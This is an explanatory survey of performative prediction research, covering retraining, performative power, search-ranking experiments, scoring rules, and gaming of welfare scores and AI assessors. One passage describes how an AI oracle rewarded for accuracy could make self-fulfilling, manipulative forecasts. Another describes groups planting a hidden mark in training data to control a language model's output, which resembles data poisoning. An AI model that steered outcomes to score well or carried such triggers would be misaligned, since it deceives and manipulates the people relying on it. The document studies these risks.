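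The guarantee uses ordinary regret, not the Stackelberg regret from the section on gaming, so it does not account for how people would have responded to a different model. The method therefore guarantees stability for any distribution map, but not an optimal model.

The result also helps when several institutions share the same population. Earlier work required them to meet a joint condition, which gets harder as their number grows. Four lenders with a *ρ* of 0.6 each, for example, meet the condition separately but not jointly. Farina and Perdomo show that if each lender uses a no-regret learner on its own data, the history of their models is stable as a whole, meaning that no lender could lower its loss by switching to one fixed model.

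The practical drawback is the number of models the institution has to try on real people. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), the same two researchers give the example of a large platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can release a new model only a few dozen times a year. They give a method for which the number of releases grows with

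number of parameters × log(1 ÷ allowed error)

For ten parameters and an allowed error of 0.001, that is about 70 releases, ignoring constants and smaller factors. The earlier approach would need about a thousand, or a million if the loss lacks curvature. They also prove that no method can do much better when the allowed error is small. When *ρ* is at most 1, the institution doesn't need to randomise, because the average of the models in the mixture is also a stable model.

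### What retraining favours

If a model strongly influences its own data, one might expect retraining to amplify whatever the first version happened to predict. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that under some conditions it does the opposite and recovers the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, which he calls the stable signal. In his example, a video site predicts how long visitors will watch each video and displays the ones with high predictions more prominently. Watch time then depends on both the video's quality and the prediction:

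average watch time = *α* × quality + *β* × prediction

Suppose *α* is 1 and *β* is 2, and all three quantities are measured relative to the average video, so they can be negative. If the first model predicts 0 for every video, successive rounds of retraining give a video of quality 1 predictions of 1, 3, 7 and 15, which grow without limit.

Hardt adds a penalty on large predictions, known as regularisation. Designers normally use it to stop a model from fitting noise, but here it limits the model's influence on its own data. A penalty of strength *δ* divides each round's result by 1 + *δ*. If *δ* is 4, the prediction for the video goes from 0 to 0.2, 0.28 and 0.312, and settles at one third. The prediction for a video of quality 2 settles at two thirds. These predictions are too small, but they rank the videos by quality, whatever the first model predicted.

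The site can also work out the feedback strength without waiting for the predictions to settle. The first two steps are 0.2 and 0.08, so the second is 0.4 times the first. Multiplying 0.4 by 1 + *δ* gives *β* = 2, which the site can then use to calculate the quality.

Hardt's result depends on the model influencing every video equally. A second video might also have quality 1, but with watch time that responds twice as strongly to promotion, so that its *β* is 4. Its prediction would then settle at 1, three times that of the first video. Retraining then rewards responsiveness to promotion as well as quality. Hardt's equations allow for such differences, and for effects that change over time, but in those cases the stable predictions may not be proportional to quality.

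### What a stable model can get wrong

A model is stable when the institution's own data give it no reason to change the model, which is why Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers. An institution can test for stability by refitting the model on the data it has and checking whether the new one does better. It generally cannot test for optimality this way, because its data don't show how people would respond to a model it hasn't used.

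A lender could escape the echo chamber by comparing the results of cut-offs it has used. At 65 it makes five bad loans, and if it tried 66 it would make four. If it kept moving the cut-off in the direction that improved its actual results, it would reach 70, whereas retraining at 65 would leave the cut-off at 65.

Stable models can be much worse than this. In the video example, the stable model without a penalty predicts −1 for a video of quality 1, and the prediction comes true because 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1. The site ranks its videos from worst to best. Retraining from any other starting point would move away from this model, but a site that happened to deploy it would find nothing wrong in its data.

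Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecast can match outcomes on average, for every group one might check, and still have the highest possible performative risk. Suppose a lender sets interest rates from its forecasts, and those forecasts are entirely self-fulfilling, so that when it forecasts a 50% chance of repayment, exactly half of those customers repay. A lender that forecasts 50% for everyone is then perfectly calibrated (its forecasts match the rates at which people repay) and stable. But it can't tell who will repay, and its loss of ¼ is the highest that any forecast produces. Forecasting 100% for everyone would bring the loss to zero, because everyone would repay.

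A forecast of 0% repayment would also always be correct, because everyone would default. Both forecasts are stable and optimal, with a loss of zero, but the second harms the customers. Performative risk measures only how well the model predicts, so neither stability nor optimality guarantees a good result for the people it judges unless the designer includes their interests in the loss.

A stable model can also be better than the optimal one for the people it judges. In the running example, the lender's good applicants spend much less on points at the stable cut-off of 65 than at the optimal cut-off of 70.

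### A dropout warning system in Wisconsin

Some schools use predictions in the hope of changing the outcomes predicted. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which estimated each middle-school pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, studied about 215,000 pupils who were scored in eighth grade, at around age 13 or 14. The system labelled pupils high risk if their estimated chance was below about 75.5%, low risk if it was above about 81.5%, and moderate risk in between. The department advised schools to attend to high-risk pupils first, but didn't require it.

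If the warnings worked, they would become less accurate, because pupils labelled high-risk would get help and be more likely to graduate. The researchers tested this by comparing pupils just below a cutoff between risk labels with pupils just above it, a method called regression discontinuity. These pupils should be nearly identical except for their labels.

| Change of label | Estimated change in on-time graduation | 95% interval | Pupils near the line |
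|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |

Both estimates are in the hoped-for direction, but both intervals include zero, so the labels may have had no effect. Farina and Perdomo cite this study as evidence that the chance of graduating jumps at the cut-off, which is a stronger claim than the data support. An effect of five points would still be substantial, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th.

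Farina and Perdomo also argue that thresholds like these make the distribution map jump, so the original convergence theorem doesn't apply. This is true of the imaginary school, where the pupils share one forecast and cross the line together. When scores are spread out, each pupil's outcome can jump at the line without the population's outcomes jumping. In Wisconsin, moving the high-risk line by 0.01 would have changed the labels of roughly 900 pupils in the districts that used the system. Even if each label raised the chance of graduating by 4.8 percentage points, the number of graduates would have changed by only about 45. A smaller move would have had a proportionally smaller effect, which is the kind of gradual response the theorem assumes.

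The department trained new models every year, but any effect of a new model would take about five years to affect later ones, because each model could be trained only on pupils whose graduation results were known. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21, for example, used pupils who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. The first scores in the study date from 2013–14, so the data mixed pupils whom the warnings could have influenced with pupils who had never had one.

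Retraining didn't make the forecasts accurate either. Pupils at every level of risk graduated more often than the system predicted, and the errors were larger for white pupils. Around 80% of white pupils with a score of about 0.35 graduated, the same rate as for non-white pupils with a score of about 0.6. A five-point effect of the warnings is far too small to explain these gaps. A school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would therefore have put white pupils ahead of non-white pupils who were just as likely to drop out.

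The researchers also asked whether schools needed individual predictions. They found that a model using only facts about a pupil's school and district, such as size, budget and average income, would have picked a group of pupils at least as suitable for extra help. Five schools accounted for a tenth of the state's dropouts. Adding individual data such as test scores and absences made the predictions slightly more accurate, but the researchers found no evidence that the extra accuracy helped more pupils graduate.

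## Predictions that steer people, and people who push back together

In the last section, a lender with two types of customer got its lowest loss from forecasts that were wrong on average. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain how this can happen by splitting a new model's performative risk, its loss on the data it produces, into two parts:

performative risk = loss on today's data + (loss on the data the model produces − loss on today's data)

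A model can lower the first part of the loss by learning more about people as they are now. It can lower the second only by changing people so that they become easier to predict, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering. The table splits the lender's losses into these two parts, where "today's data" means the records from before the lender made any forecasts.

| Model | *θ* | Loss on today's data | Change from steering | Performative risk |
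|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 0.200 | 0.2100 | −0.0080 | 0.2020 |
| Stable | 0.222 | 0.2105 | −0.0099 | 0.2006 |
| Optimal | 0.250 | 0.2125 | −0.0125 | 0.2000 |

The optimal model fits today's customers worst, but it gains more from steering customers than it loses in fit. Part of that gain comes from making type B customers worse off. They get lower forecasts and pay more interest, so 27.5% of them repay instead of 30%, which makes their repayment easier to predict.

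### Performative power

A firm can gain from steering only if people change when its model does. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of this:

performative power = the largest average change in people's data that the firm could cause by any of the actions open to it

The investigator decides which actions, people and data to consider. For a video platform, the data might be how long viewers spend on one genre, or what kind of videos creators make.

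Starting from the applicants' original scores, the lender can make them add at most 55 points in total with any single cut-off, which gives it a power of 0.54 points per applicant. If applicants could borrow elsewhere on terms worth 6, the lender's loan would be worth only 4 more to them. They would then buy at most four points each, and the lender's power would fall to 0.10. If the lender could instead set a personal cut-off for each applicant, ten points above their score where the scale allows, its power would rise to about 9.5.

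Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner prove similar results in a model of strategic classification. Outside options reduce a firm's power, and the ability to personalise decisions increases it. If two firms offer interchangeable services, neither has any power, because people can go to the other firm instead of adapting.

They also prove that a firm's gain from taking steering into account is at most its performative power times a constant that depends on how sensitive the loss is to changes in the data. A firm with no power might as well train on the data it has, just as a small seller has to accept the market price. The result only sets an upper limit, so a powerful firm may still gain little.

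### How far search ranking moves clicks

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results, and the EU's top court upheld the decision in 2024. The case raised the question of how much a search engine can change what people click by rearranging a page. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt tested this without Google's cooperation in *An engine not a camera* (2024).

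The researchers recruited 85 people, who installed a browser extension and searched as usual. At each search, the extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds while it picked an arrangement at random. It left some pages unchanged. On others it swapped two of the first three ordinary results, hid the adverts or shopping boxes at the top, or did both. It recorded the position of each click but not the search terms. From September 2023 to January 2024 it recorded 56,971 clicks, of which the researchers kept 45,625. They dropped clicks on pages where the extension couldn't identify the results reliably, and clicks from each person's first four days, in case people behaved differently while the study was new.

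On Google, the first result got 43% of clicks in its usual position and 24% when the extension moved it down one place. Moving it down two places lowered its share by about another 8 percentage points. The researchers estimated the effect of adverts and shopping boxes from the searches where Google displayed a box, only 3.2% of the total.

| Change to the page | Share of its clicks the first result loses |
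|---|---|
| Shopping box added | 23% |
| Adverts and shopping box added | 44% |
| Moved down one place, shopping box added | 53% |
| Moved down one place, adverts and shopping box added | 66% |

Whichever result came first got the most clicks, so a search engine that judged its ranking by clicks alone would find support for almost any order. Google's order wasn't arbitrary, though, since its first choice got more clicks in the top place than the other results did when the extension put them there.

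To turn this into a measure of power over another company, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues imagine a website that gets 80% of its visitors from Google, with 70% of those visitors arriving when the site is among the top two results. They assume that the average loss across the two positions is four fifths of 66%, or about 53%. Google could then redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the site's traffic.

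The participants were people the researchers knew or contacted personally, so the exact percentages may not hold for everyone. The Bing results rest on only about 600 searches. The changes were small enough that participants in a trial run didn't appear to notice them. The Commission had to stop its own Bing experiment after a week because users were sensitive to the worse results. A search engine that used its power more heavily might therefore lose users and some of that power.

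### Forecasts that bring themselves about

A system can steer people even if it only makes predictions. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, compare two kinds of hospital model. One predicts which patients will soon be readmitted, so that staff can prevent it. The other predicts which patients will die, and doctors may respond to a high risk by withdrawing life-saving treatment. If both models influence care, the first will look less accurate because staff prevented some of the readmissions it predicted, and the second will look more accurate because some patients died after doctors withdrew treatment.

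This worries some AI safety researchers because one proposal for making very capable AI safe is to build an oracle, which answers questions or makes forecasts but doesn't act on goals of its own. If developers reward an oracle for accuracy, it could score better by making forecasts that change the world to match them.

Ordinary training on historical records doesn't reward this directly, because the system's forecasts cannot change what has already happened. But there are several ways it could arise without anyone intending it:

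- Developers might test several versions on real users and keep the most accurate. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner count such tests as a way of optimising with steering included. If the lender in the first table tested its models this way, it would choose the one that steers customers most.
- A system might consider several possible forecasts and give the one it expects to score best. If it can predict how people will react to each, its choice will take those reactions into account.
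- The training data might contain other forecasters' predictions that came true because people believed them, and the system might learn to do the same.

These are theoretical arguments, and it is unclear how likely each one is in practice.

### What a scoring rule rewards

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what it believes. The squared loss from the last section is an example. If a forecaster gives an event probability *p* and its real probability is *q*, then

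expected loss = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first term is smallest when the forecast is honest. The second measures how uncertain the event is, and a forecaster normally can't affect it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956. But if the forecast influences *q*, the forecaster can also lower its loss by making the event nearly certain either to happen or not to happen.

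*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers see the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money. Under the paper's formula for their reaction, the probability of a run exactly matches the forecast if the forecast is 10%, 60% or 90%. The table shows the expected squared loss for these three forecasts and two others.

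| Forecast chance of a run | Actual chance after the forecast | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Forecasting that a bank run is certain gets the best score, even though that forecast is slightly inaccurate and almost ruins the bank. A forecast of a 10% chance of a run would have been perfectly accurate.

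Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when forecasts affect events, every strictly proper scoring rule (one where only an honest forecast gets the best expected score if forecasts don't affect events) will in some cases score an inaccurate forecast above an accurate one. This can happen even when only one accurate forecast exists and the forecast has a weak effect on events. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly accurate. In their simulations with a quadratic rule, errors above 5 to 10% were common.

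For yes-or-no questions, they show how to design rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as the designer likes, provided there is a limit on how strongly forecasts affect events. The error is at most

strength of the forecast's effect × steepness of the reward ÷ severity of the penalty

Here the steepness measures how fast an honest forecaster's expected score changes as the event becomes more likely, and the severity measures how heavily the rule penalizes a wrong probability. A rule that gives honest forecasters an expected score proportional to e^(50*q*) makes the steepness small relative to the severity. In the bank example, the best-scoring forecast under this rule is 92.7%, and the actual chance of a run is then 91.6%. The forecast is nearly accurate, but it still makes a run likely, because this rule gives higher expected scores when a run is likely. With e^(−50*q*)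 instead, the best-scoring forecast is 8.9% and the actual chance is 9.6%. A designer who knows that no run is the better outcome could choose the second rule, but under either rule the penalty for the same error is about 10²¹ times larger at one end of the scale than at the other, which would make the rule hard to use in practice.

For questions with more than two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) also finds that ordinary proper scoring rules can reward manipulation. It constructs a class of rules that avoids this in a model with yes-or-no questions and audits.

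Another approach is to ask for a separate forecast for each action a decision-maker might take. Suppose a struggling bank has a 70% chance of survival if the government rescues it and 5% if it doesn't, and the government will take whichever action has the better forecast. An honest forecaster expects a loss of 0.21, because the government rescues the bank. If the forecaster falsely claims that a rescue has only a 1% chance of working, the government does nothing, so the false forecast is never tested and the forecaster's expected loss is 0.0475.

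Using two forecasters can remove this incentive. Each forecaster's reward is the other's loss minus its own, and the government relies on the more hopeful forecast for each action. If both are honest, each earns zero whatever the government does, so neither gains from steering the decision. If one gives a falsely low forecast for the rescue, the government still uses the other's 70% and goes ahead, and the liar loses 0.48 on average. This works if the two forecasters know the same things. If one knows more about some actions, it earns more when the government takes them, so it again has a reason to influence the choice. The two might also collude.

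Developers could also avoid rewarding a system for its influence. Oesterheld and colleagues show that prediction markets, like the repeated retraining and no-regret learning covered in the last section, lead to accurate or nearly accurate forecasts. In the bank example, though, a forecast of a 90% chance of a run is also accurate.

### Groups that change the training data

People can also steer a model if enough of them change the data it learns from. In strategic classification, the institution chooses a rule and people adapt to it. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) studies the reverse order, in which a group agrees on a change to its members' data and the firm then trains a model on the result. The members have to coordinate because one person's data is too small a share of the total to affect the model.

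If the group makes up a share *α* of the population, the firm trains on a mixture:

training data = *α* × the group's altered data + (1 − *α*) × everyone else's data

The group might want the model to associate a hidden mark with a particular label. Video creators, for instance, could add an invisible watermark so that a platform learns to rate watermarked videos highly. During training, every member adds the mark to their data and gives it the chosen label. The group succeeds to the extent that the finished model gives this label to anything with the mark. If *ξ* is the share of ordinary data that already carries the mark, and the firm's classifier is the best possible for its training data, then

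success rate ≥ 1 − *ξ* × (1 − *α*) ÷ *α*

This works because the classifier predicts the most common label among marked records. If the mark is rare, even a small group supplies most of those records.

| Group's share | Guaranteed success if 0.1% of ordinary data has the mark | If 1% does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 80% | none |
| 1% | 90% | 1% |
| 5% | 98% | 81% |
| 10% | 99% | 91% |

People often can't change their labels. A borrower can add an odd phrase to a loan application, but can't make the lender record a default as a repayment. If only borrowers who repay use the phrase, the lender's model may still learn to treat it as a sign of repayment, but the group has to be larger. If every kind of record has at least a 10% chance of having the chosen label, and 0.1% of ordinary data contains the phrase, guaranteeing a 90% success rate takes about 9% of the population, instead of the 1% needed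 when members can also change their labels.

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues tested both methods on 29,783 résumés from a platform for freelancers. They trained a language model more than 2,000 times to predict up to ten IT skills from a résumé. A simulated group marked résumés with an unusual small dash after every twentieth word. When the group could change both text and labels, it controlled the model's output reliably with less than 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés. When it could change only the text, it had to mark about 10% of the résumés that listed the chosen skill, or 1 to 5% of all the data. The model then included that skill among its predictions but didn't reliably rank it first. Training for longer made the model easier to control, as the theory predicts, because a better-fitted model learns rare patterns more accurately.

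The researchers edited the résumés themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that real freelancers could organise this. The technique resembles data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts training data. A firm that looked for such attacks might detect the dashes.

A group has more to gain from controlling a platform's predictions when those predictions have more effect on its members' income. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that, if the mark doesn't affect ordinary income, a member's average gain is the success rate times the value of the platform's promotion. If promotion brings in 20 extra a month and the group succeeds 90% of the time, members gain 18 a month on average.

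People who don't join may benefit too. If membership costs *c* and outsiders get a fraction *γ* of the benefit, joining is worthwhile only when the group's success exceeds *c* ÷ (1 − *γ*). If *c* is 0.1 and outsiders get 80% of the benefit, success has to exceed 0.5. Above that level, everyone has a reason to join and the group sustains itself. Below it, someone has to pay or otherwise persuade people to take part.

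### When several groups act at once

Much of the newer work no longer assumes a single, well-organised group that knows the whole population. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) gives guarantees whose values a group can estimate from its own members' data. *Sync or Sink* (2025) allows for members who carry out the plan imperfectly. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) considers several groups and can measure their joint success by the success of the least successful group.

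*A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) combines the last idea with guarantees for finite samples. Suppose a group with 2% of the data uses a unique mark, and a second group that wants a different label then adopts the same mark. If the second group has 1% of the data, the first still wins by one percentage point, but if it has 3%, the second group wins. If both want the same label, their shares add up, and if they use different marks, they don't affect each other. Groups with a common cause but different demands should therefore at least agree on who uses which mark.

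Battiloro and colleagues confirmed that their guarantees hold for classifiers trained on artificial data and on US census data edited to imitate such groups. The guarantees are conservative because they allow for sampling error. With 25,000 training records, ten labels and a mark that nobody else uses, a group needs about a tenth of the data before the formula gives any guarantee at 95% confidence. The 125 résumés that worked in the earlier experiment are far fewer than that. A small group would have to test its plan on its own model, since it can't use the guarantee to predict whether it will succeed.

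Battiloro and colleagues cite work showing that collective action can be less effective when a firm uses differentially private training, which limits how much any one person's data can affect a model. Stronger privacy protection could therefore make it harder for users to influence a platform together.

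## How people behave when they know an AI is assessing them

Researchers simulated most of the gaming described in the earlier sections, so those results depend on assumptions about how people respond. Studies of real people have more mixed results, partly because participants knew different amounts about the rule. Some had the exact formula, some could see which questions affected their score but not how the answers counted, and some knew only that an AI would judge them.

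### A welfare score whose formula got out

The best evidence on how people respond to a known formula comes from a rule written by hand rather than learned from data. Between 1994 and 2003, Colombian municipalities interviewed households in poorer neighbourhoods for a Census of the Poor. A computer program turned their answers about housing, utilities, education and family circumstances into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance, and later for other programmes.

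At first, local officials didn't have the formula, and many residents thought that an interview was enough to qualify. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) found that municipalities held unusually many interviews around mayoral elections in those years. Some time after July 1997, municipal administrators received the formula in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, far more people scored just below the eligibility line than just above it, and the difference grew over the following years.

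To check whether manipulation caused the jump at 47 in the census scores, Camacho and Conover applied the same formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, whose respondents had nothing to gain from a low score. The survey scores showed no jump at 47, so a recession or a quirk of the formula is unlikely to explain the one in the census.

Much of the manipulation seems to have happened in municipal offices. In one municipality, about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods, interviewed on the same day, had a score of 31 and the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions. Across the country, Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97% scored below 47 and 91% were interviewed after 1997. The scores mostly matched the answers on file, so whoever was cheating usually altered the answers and let the program calculate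 the score. Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that three million people had altered scores.

The pattern resembles the one in New York's exams, where teachers could set the scores themselves. An official who knows the formula can lower a family's score with almost no effort by typing in different answers, while the family can't easily move to a worse house to lower it. Officials also had a motive, since families who gained benefits might vote for the mayor's party. The jump at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were closer, but only in the six months before an election.

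Nobody released the formula at random, so the case for cause and effect rests mainly on timing. The Kenyan app experiment, which did vary what people could see, also supports a causal link. The Colombian government changed the questions for its second census, which began in 2003, and kept the new formula secret. Camacho and Conover cite a study by Bottia and colleagues that found individuals manipulating that census too.

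### A secret formula with visible questions

Most governments that score households this way keep the formula secret, but households can still see what interviewers ask. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, tested how people respond to a single new question. They worked with the Indonesian government on its 2015 census for anti-poverty programmes, which covered 25 million households. They randomly assigned each of the country's 34 provinces a question about either flat-screen televisions or the number of rooms in the house. Separately, they randomly assigned each province a question about either mobile phone SIM cards or modern toilets. The final formula used none of the new questions, but households could not have known that.

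About six months later, a separate national survey, which plays no part in deciding benefits, recorded what people said they owned. Households in the television provinces were 15% less likely to report a flat-screen television, which only about 11% of Indonesian households owned. If ownership hadn't changed, roughly one owner in seven didn't report it.

Sales figures suggest that television ownership hadn't fallen. Retailers in the television provinces sold as many sets as before, and Banerjee and colleagues estimate that at least 96% of the drop in reported ownership came from misreporting, which is gaming in the strict sense. Hiding a television is much easier than going without one, and people often tell stories of households covering theirs with a cloth when an interviewer arrives.

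The other three questions had no detectable effect, and the television effect had disappeared by March 2017. In an earlier draft, Banerjee and colleagues offer an explanation, which they admit is speculative, for why televisions were different. They estimated that if the formula had included the new questions, denying a television would have raised many owners' chance of qualifying by 12 percentage points, compared with 3.5 to 7 points for the other items. They add that interviewers see the rooms and the toilet as they walk through a house, and that SIM cards are too common to mark a family as well off. The television result is somewhat fragile. Without the control variables, it is no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing four questions at once.

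### The AI assessment effect

People who know neither the formula nor the questions an AI uses to assess them have to guess what will score well. Laws in the EU, Illinois and New York City that require organisations to disclose such assessments will put more people in this position. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, found that many people assume an AI values analytical thinking and neglects emotion and intuition. Across twelve studies with 13,342 participants, people who expected an AI to assess them presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than people who expected a human, which the researchers call the AI assessment effect.

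In one of these studies, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college. The researchers told some that an AI would assess how they approached a task and the rest that a person would, but did not describe the task to either group. Participants then rated statements such as "I would figure things out logically" from 1 to 7. The analytical statements averaged 6.00 among those expecting an AI and 5.59 among those expecting a person, and the intuitive ones averaged 4.20 and 4.82 respectively. Both differences are just over 0.4 of a standard deviation, a small to medium effect. Participants also thought that the AI put much more emphasis on analytical qualities than the person did (5.79 against 4.19).

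Nothing depended on those answers, but in a later study 1,789 people competed for places in a research pool by ranking eight traits, four analytical and four intuitive, according to how well each described them. The ranks of the four analytical traits add up to 10 for someone who puts them all first and 26 for someone who puts them all last. People who expected an algorithm to assess them tended to rank the analytical traits higher, with a median total of 16, compared with 18 for people who expected a person. The effect was smaller, at about 0.2 standard deviations.

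Goergen and colleagues also tested the idea on the freelancing site Upwork, where they advertised for an event planner and asked applicants to rate themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical). The 278 applicants rated themselves 4.41 on average when the advert mentioned assessment by AI and 4.02 when it mentioned a human. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.01 to 0.49 standard deviations, so the true effect could be close to zero. The researchers also could not guarantee that applicants were randomly assigned to the two adverts. The application form asked people to convince the AI (or the recruiter) and to say directly how analytical they were, which few real forms do.

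Another study included people who described themselves with no assessor. Their analytical score averaged 5.42, compared with 5.60 under human assessment and 5.85 under AI assessment. If 5.42 is close to the truth, people exaggerate how analytical they are to both kinds of assessor, but more than twice as much to an AI.

The researchers also used this study to estimate who would be hired. If a hypothetical employer wanted people with an analytical score above 6, 27% of participants would be selected only if an AI rather than a human assessed them. The researchers chose 6 as an example, but they report similar patterns for other cut-offs. Part of the 27% may be ordinary fluctuation, since people don't answer such questions exactly the same way twice.

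Like the lender, an employer could raise its cut-off to compensate for exaggeration. But if some people exaggerate more than others, it will still select people partly for their willingness to adapt.

### What weakens the effect

If people change their behaviour because of a belief about AI, changing the belief should change the behaviour. Goergen and colleagues tested this in two experiments with the trait-ranking task. In a third, they told some participants that an AI would assess them in the early stages but a human would make the final decision. Each experiment had more than 2,300 participants. The table shows the median rank total, where a lower number means that participants described themselves as more analytical.

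| What was different for the third group | Human assessor | AI assessor | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote down why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| Wrote down why the algorithm might focus on emotion and intuition | 20 | 19 | 21 |
| Expected an AI first and a human for the final decision | 20 | 18 | 19 |

When people questioned the belief, the effect disappeared, and when they argued for the opposite belief, it reversed. But the writing task put many people off. In the first experiment, 196 people dropped out of the third group, compared with 27 and 28 from the other two, so those who stayed may have been more open to changing their minds. Having a human make the final decision weakened the effect but didn't remove it, so an employer can't rely on a human sign-off to get natural answers.

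A study of 1,166 people chosen to represent the US population tested whether the effect varied between individuals. It did not vary significantly with people's knowledge of AI, their opinion of it or their experience with job applications. The effect was weaker among older people, but the researchers tested many characteristics, so this one result could be due to chance.

Goergen and colleagues examined only one dimension of personality in detail, though participants in one study also described themselves as less creative and less inclined to take risks when an AI was assessing them. Job applicants who describe themselves as less creative hurt their chances if the employer's model rewards creativity, like the applicants who bought points to meet a cut-off that the lender wasn't using.

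Outside the laboratory, the link between believing that an AI is the assessor and changing one's behaviour looks weak. Goergen and colleagues surveyed 1,421 job applicants who had played an employment software company's assessment games. The company had not told them who or what assessed them, but most suspected an algorithm. Applicants who suspected this more strongly reported adjusting their behaviour more, but the correlation was only 0.12, so suspicion accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in reported adjustment. Goergen and colleagues also cite experiments by Suen and Hung in which some AI interview designs increased faking and others reduced it.

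### Writing captions for ChatGPT

*When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) studied a task that takes effort, unlike ticking a more analytical box. In November 2024 the researchers paid 208 online workers to write captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 pictures of daily life. They told 105 of the workers that ChatGPT would grade the captions and 103 that a graduate student would, and neither group knew about the other. A caption earned a $1 bonus if it ranked in the top 30% for its picture. The researchers then had ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and three graduate students grade every caption out of 9 for how interesting, effortful and accurate it was.

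| Average per caption | Expected a human grader | Expected ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | 229 | 251 |
| Writing time in seconds | 94 | 85 |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Grade from ChatGPT | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Grade from the graduate students | 4.97 | 5.07 |

Workers who expected ChatGPT to assess them wrote longer captions and pasted text almost twice as often. Almog and colleagues take this as a sign that these workers used outside tools such as ChatGPT. They also spent less time per caption, but only because they pasted more often and pasting is quick. The two groups took equally long when captions with and without pasted text were compared separately.

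ChatGPT gave higher grades to captions written for humans, while the students gave slightly higher grades to captions written for ChatGPT. The grades differed because length counted for more with the students. An extra 100 characters raised a caption's grade by about 1 point with the students and 0.5 with ChatGPT. The captions written for ChatGPT were 22 characters longer, which should have gained them 0.22 points from the students. They gained only 0.10, so they were about 0.12 points worse than captions of the same length written for a human. Across several versions of the grading, by students and by GPT-4o, captions written for ChatGPT were worse at equal length by 12 to 20% of a standard deviation.

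Adjusting for length has a weakness, because workers chose how much to write partly according to who was grading. The people who wrote 250 characters for ChatGPT may not be comparable to those who wrote 250 for a student. Without the adjustment, an employer using human graders would have noticed no loss of quality. When the researchers compared pasted captions only with pasted ones, and unpasted only with unpasted, the students' grades did not differ significantly between the groups, but ChatGPT's still did.

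The pasting result depends on so few people that a slightly different mix in each group could have changed it a good deal. Of the 208 workers, 26 pasted text in at least 18 of the 20 rounds. The two groups differed by about 210 pasted captions, which ten or eleven people could produce by pasting in every round.

Almog and colleagues suggest that workers cared more about a human's opinion than ChatGPT's. Workers rated how happy a high score made them, regardless of what it paid, and averaged 4.41 out of 5 with a human grader and 4.09 with ChatGPT. A belief that ChatGPT is lenient can't explain the results, because each worker competed only against others with the same type of grader and a fixed share of captions won a bonus.

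Employers still have a strong reason to use AI graders, since grading every caption cost $11.67 with GPT-4o and $6,480 with the students. The effects on workers could now be larger or smaller, because today's models are much better than GPT-4o at writing and judging captions, and workers have had two more years to learn what AI graders reward and how much of the work AI can do for them.

### Writing for an AI screener

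Job applicants now have some evidence of what AI screeners prefer. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) provides evidence that language models used to screen résumés favour those they wrote themselves over equivalent résumés by people or other models. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) also reports a preference for particular models' writing, whatever the quality of the candidate. An applicant's best response to such a screener is to rewrite their résumé with the model the employer uses, which improves their chances but not their skills. Using AI this way can backfire with a human reader, though. Almog and colleagues cite research by Awuah and colleagues in which evaluators of applications to a non-governmental organisation marked down cover letters that seemed to come from ChatGPT.

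These studies measure what applicants could gain by adapting to an AI screener, not how many do so. Applicants do use AI to write. In April 2023 the site Freelancer introduced a tool that drafts cover letters. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that 64.6% of eligible workers tried it and used it for 16.8% of all letters. But they were writing to employers, so this doesn't show that they were adapting to an AI judge.

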